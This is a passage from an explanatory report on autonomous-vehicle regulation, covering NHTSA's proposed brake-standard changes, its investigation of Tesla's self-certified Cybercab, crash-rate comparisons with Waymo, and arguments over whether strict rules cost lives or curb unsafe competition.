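Under the proposal, the stopping distance for a car without a pedal starts when the software sends the braking command, so the decision to brake isn't covered. Uber's one-second wait in the Tempe crash would not have counted toward that distance. NHTSA says it is separately developing requirements for how automated vehicles perform in real driving, but it had not proposed any by late June, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Until it does, it can still investigate defects and oversee recalls, mostly after a problem appears.

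### The Cybercab investigation

Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab on September 3, 2026, without waiting for the new brake rule. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and Tesla told NHTSA that the Cybercab met every applicable standard. The agency opened an investigation the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine how much Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards don't apply to the car. In its announcement, NHTSA stressed that existing standards remain in force until it finishes revising them.

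NHTSA then sent Tesla 21 requests that it had to answer under oath, including how the car met the requirement for a foot-operated brake and whether Tesla had used temporary controls to certify it. Tesla replied by the extended deadline of October 30, but in the public version it says only that the entire file is confidential (Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). According to Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, the amount at stake is $139 million, or about $139,000 for each of the estimated 1,000 cars.

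Amazon's Zoox, whose robotaxi also lacks manual controls, took the slower route of asking NHTSA for an exemption, which it received in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). If Tesla faces no serious penalty, other companies will have less reason to apply for exemptions. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, called Tesla's decision to ignore the exemption process "gobsmacking" (Bode, 2026, *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*).

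The investigation is about whether the Cybercab meets the written standards, so it doesn't establish that the car drives less safely than its competitors. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) notes that Tesla and the administration both want to remove regulatory barriers but may disagree about how fast.

### Do strict rules cost lives?

People who favor looser rules argue that each year of delay leaves more driving to humans, who crash more often. According to IIHS, Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million driverless miles, 68% below the human rate, which implies a human rate of about 4. If a rule delays 100 million miles of driving by cars as safe as Waymo's, and people drive those miles instead, there will be roughly 270 more such crashes. Rules can also end projects. General Motors stopped work on its Origin, a vehicle without certain manual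 controls, in 2024 partly because of regulatory uncertainty, according to TTNews.

The estimate applies only to cars as safe as Waymo's. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars crashed 76% less often in Phoenix and 35% less often in San Francisco, but 4% more often in Austin, where they had driven relatively few miles. Companies that don't publish their mileage may have better or worse records than Waymo, and a rule that keeps a car off the road prevents crashes if that car is less safe than human drivers.

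People who favor stricter rules worry about competition. If one company makes its cars less cautious, its passengers notice the faster trips at once, but the added harm may not show up in the statistics for years. Competitors then have to do the same or lose customers. A common minimum standard removes that pressure, provided it covers behavior that affects safety. That condition strongly supports both dropping the pedal requirement and requiring cars to stay stopped for school buses.

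### When safety sells

Companies also use safety to attract customers. Bindley told NPR in *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that some people prefer Waymo because its cars don't get distracted. That preference gives the company a reason to protect its passengers, but less reason to protect pedestrians, who don't choose which company's cars drive past them.

A memorable crash can damage a company far out of proportion to the harm it causes, as Cruise's did. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman argues that people judge each crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to prioritize preventing failures that look foolish to a human driver, even when other failures hurt more people.

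A company can advertise safety without proving it. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) asked NHTSA in a letter to address Tesla's claims that Full Self-Driving is far safer than human driving, after a Reuters investigation found the supporting analysis weak and misleading. The office warned that such claims may affect how drivers use the system. A driver who believes them may watch the road less closely, even though the system depends on the driver to catch its mistakes.
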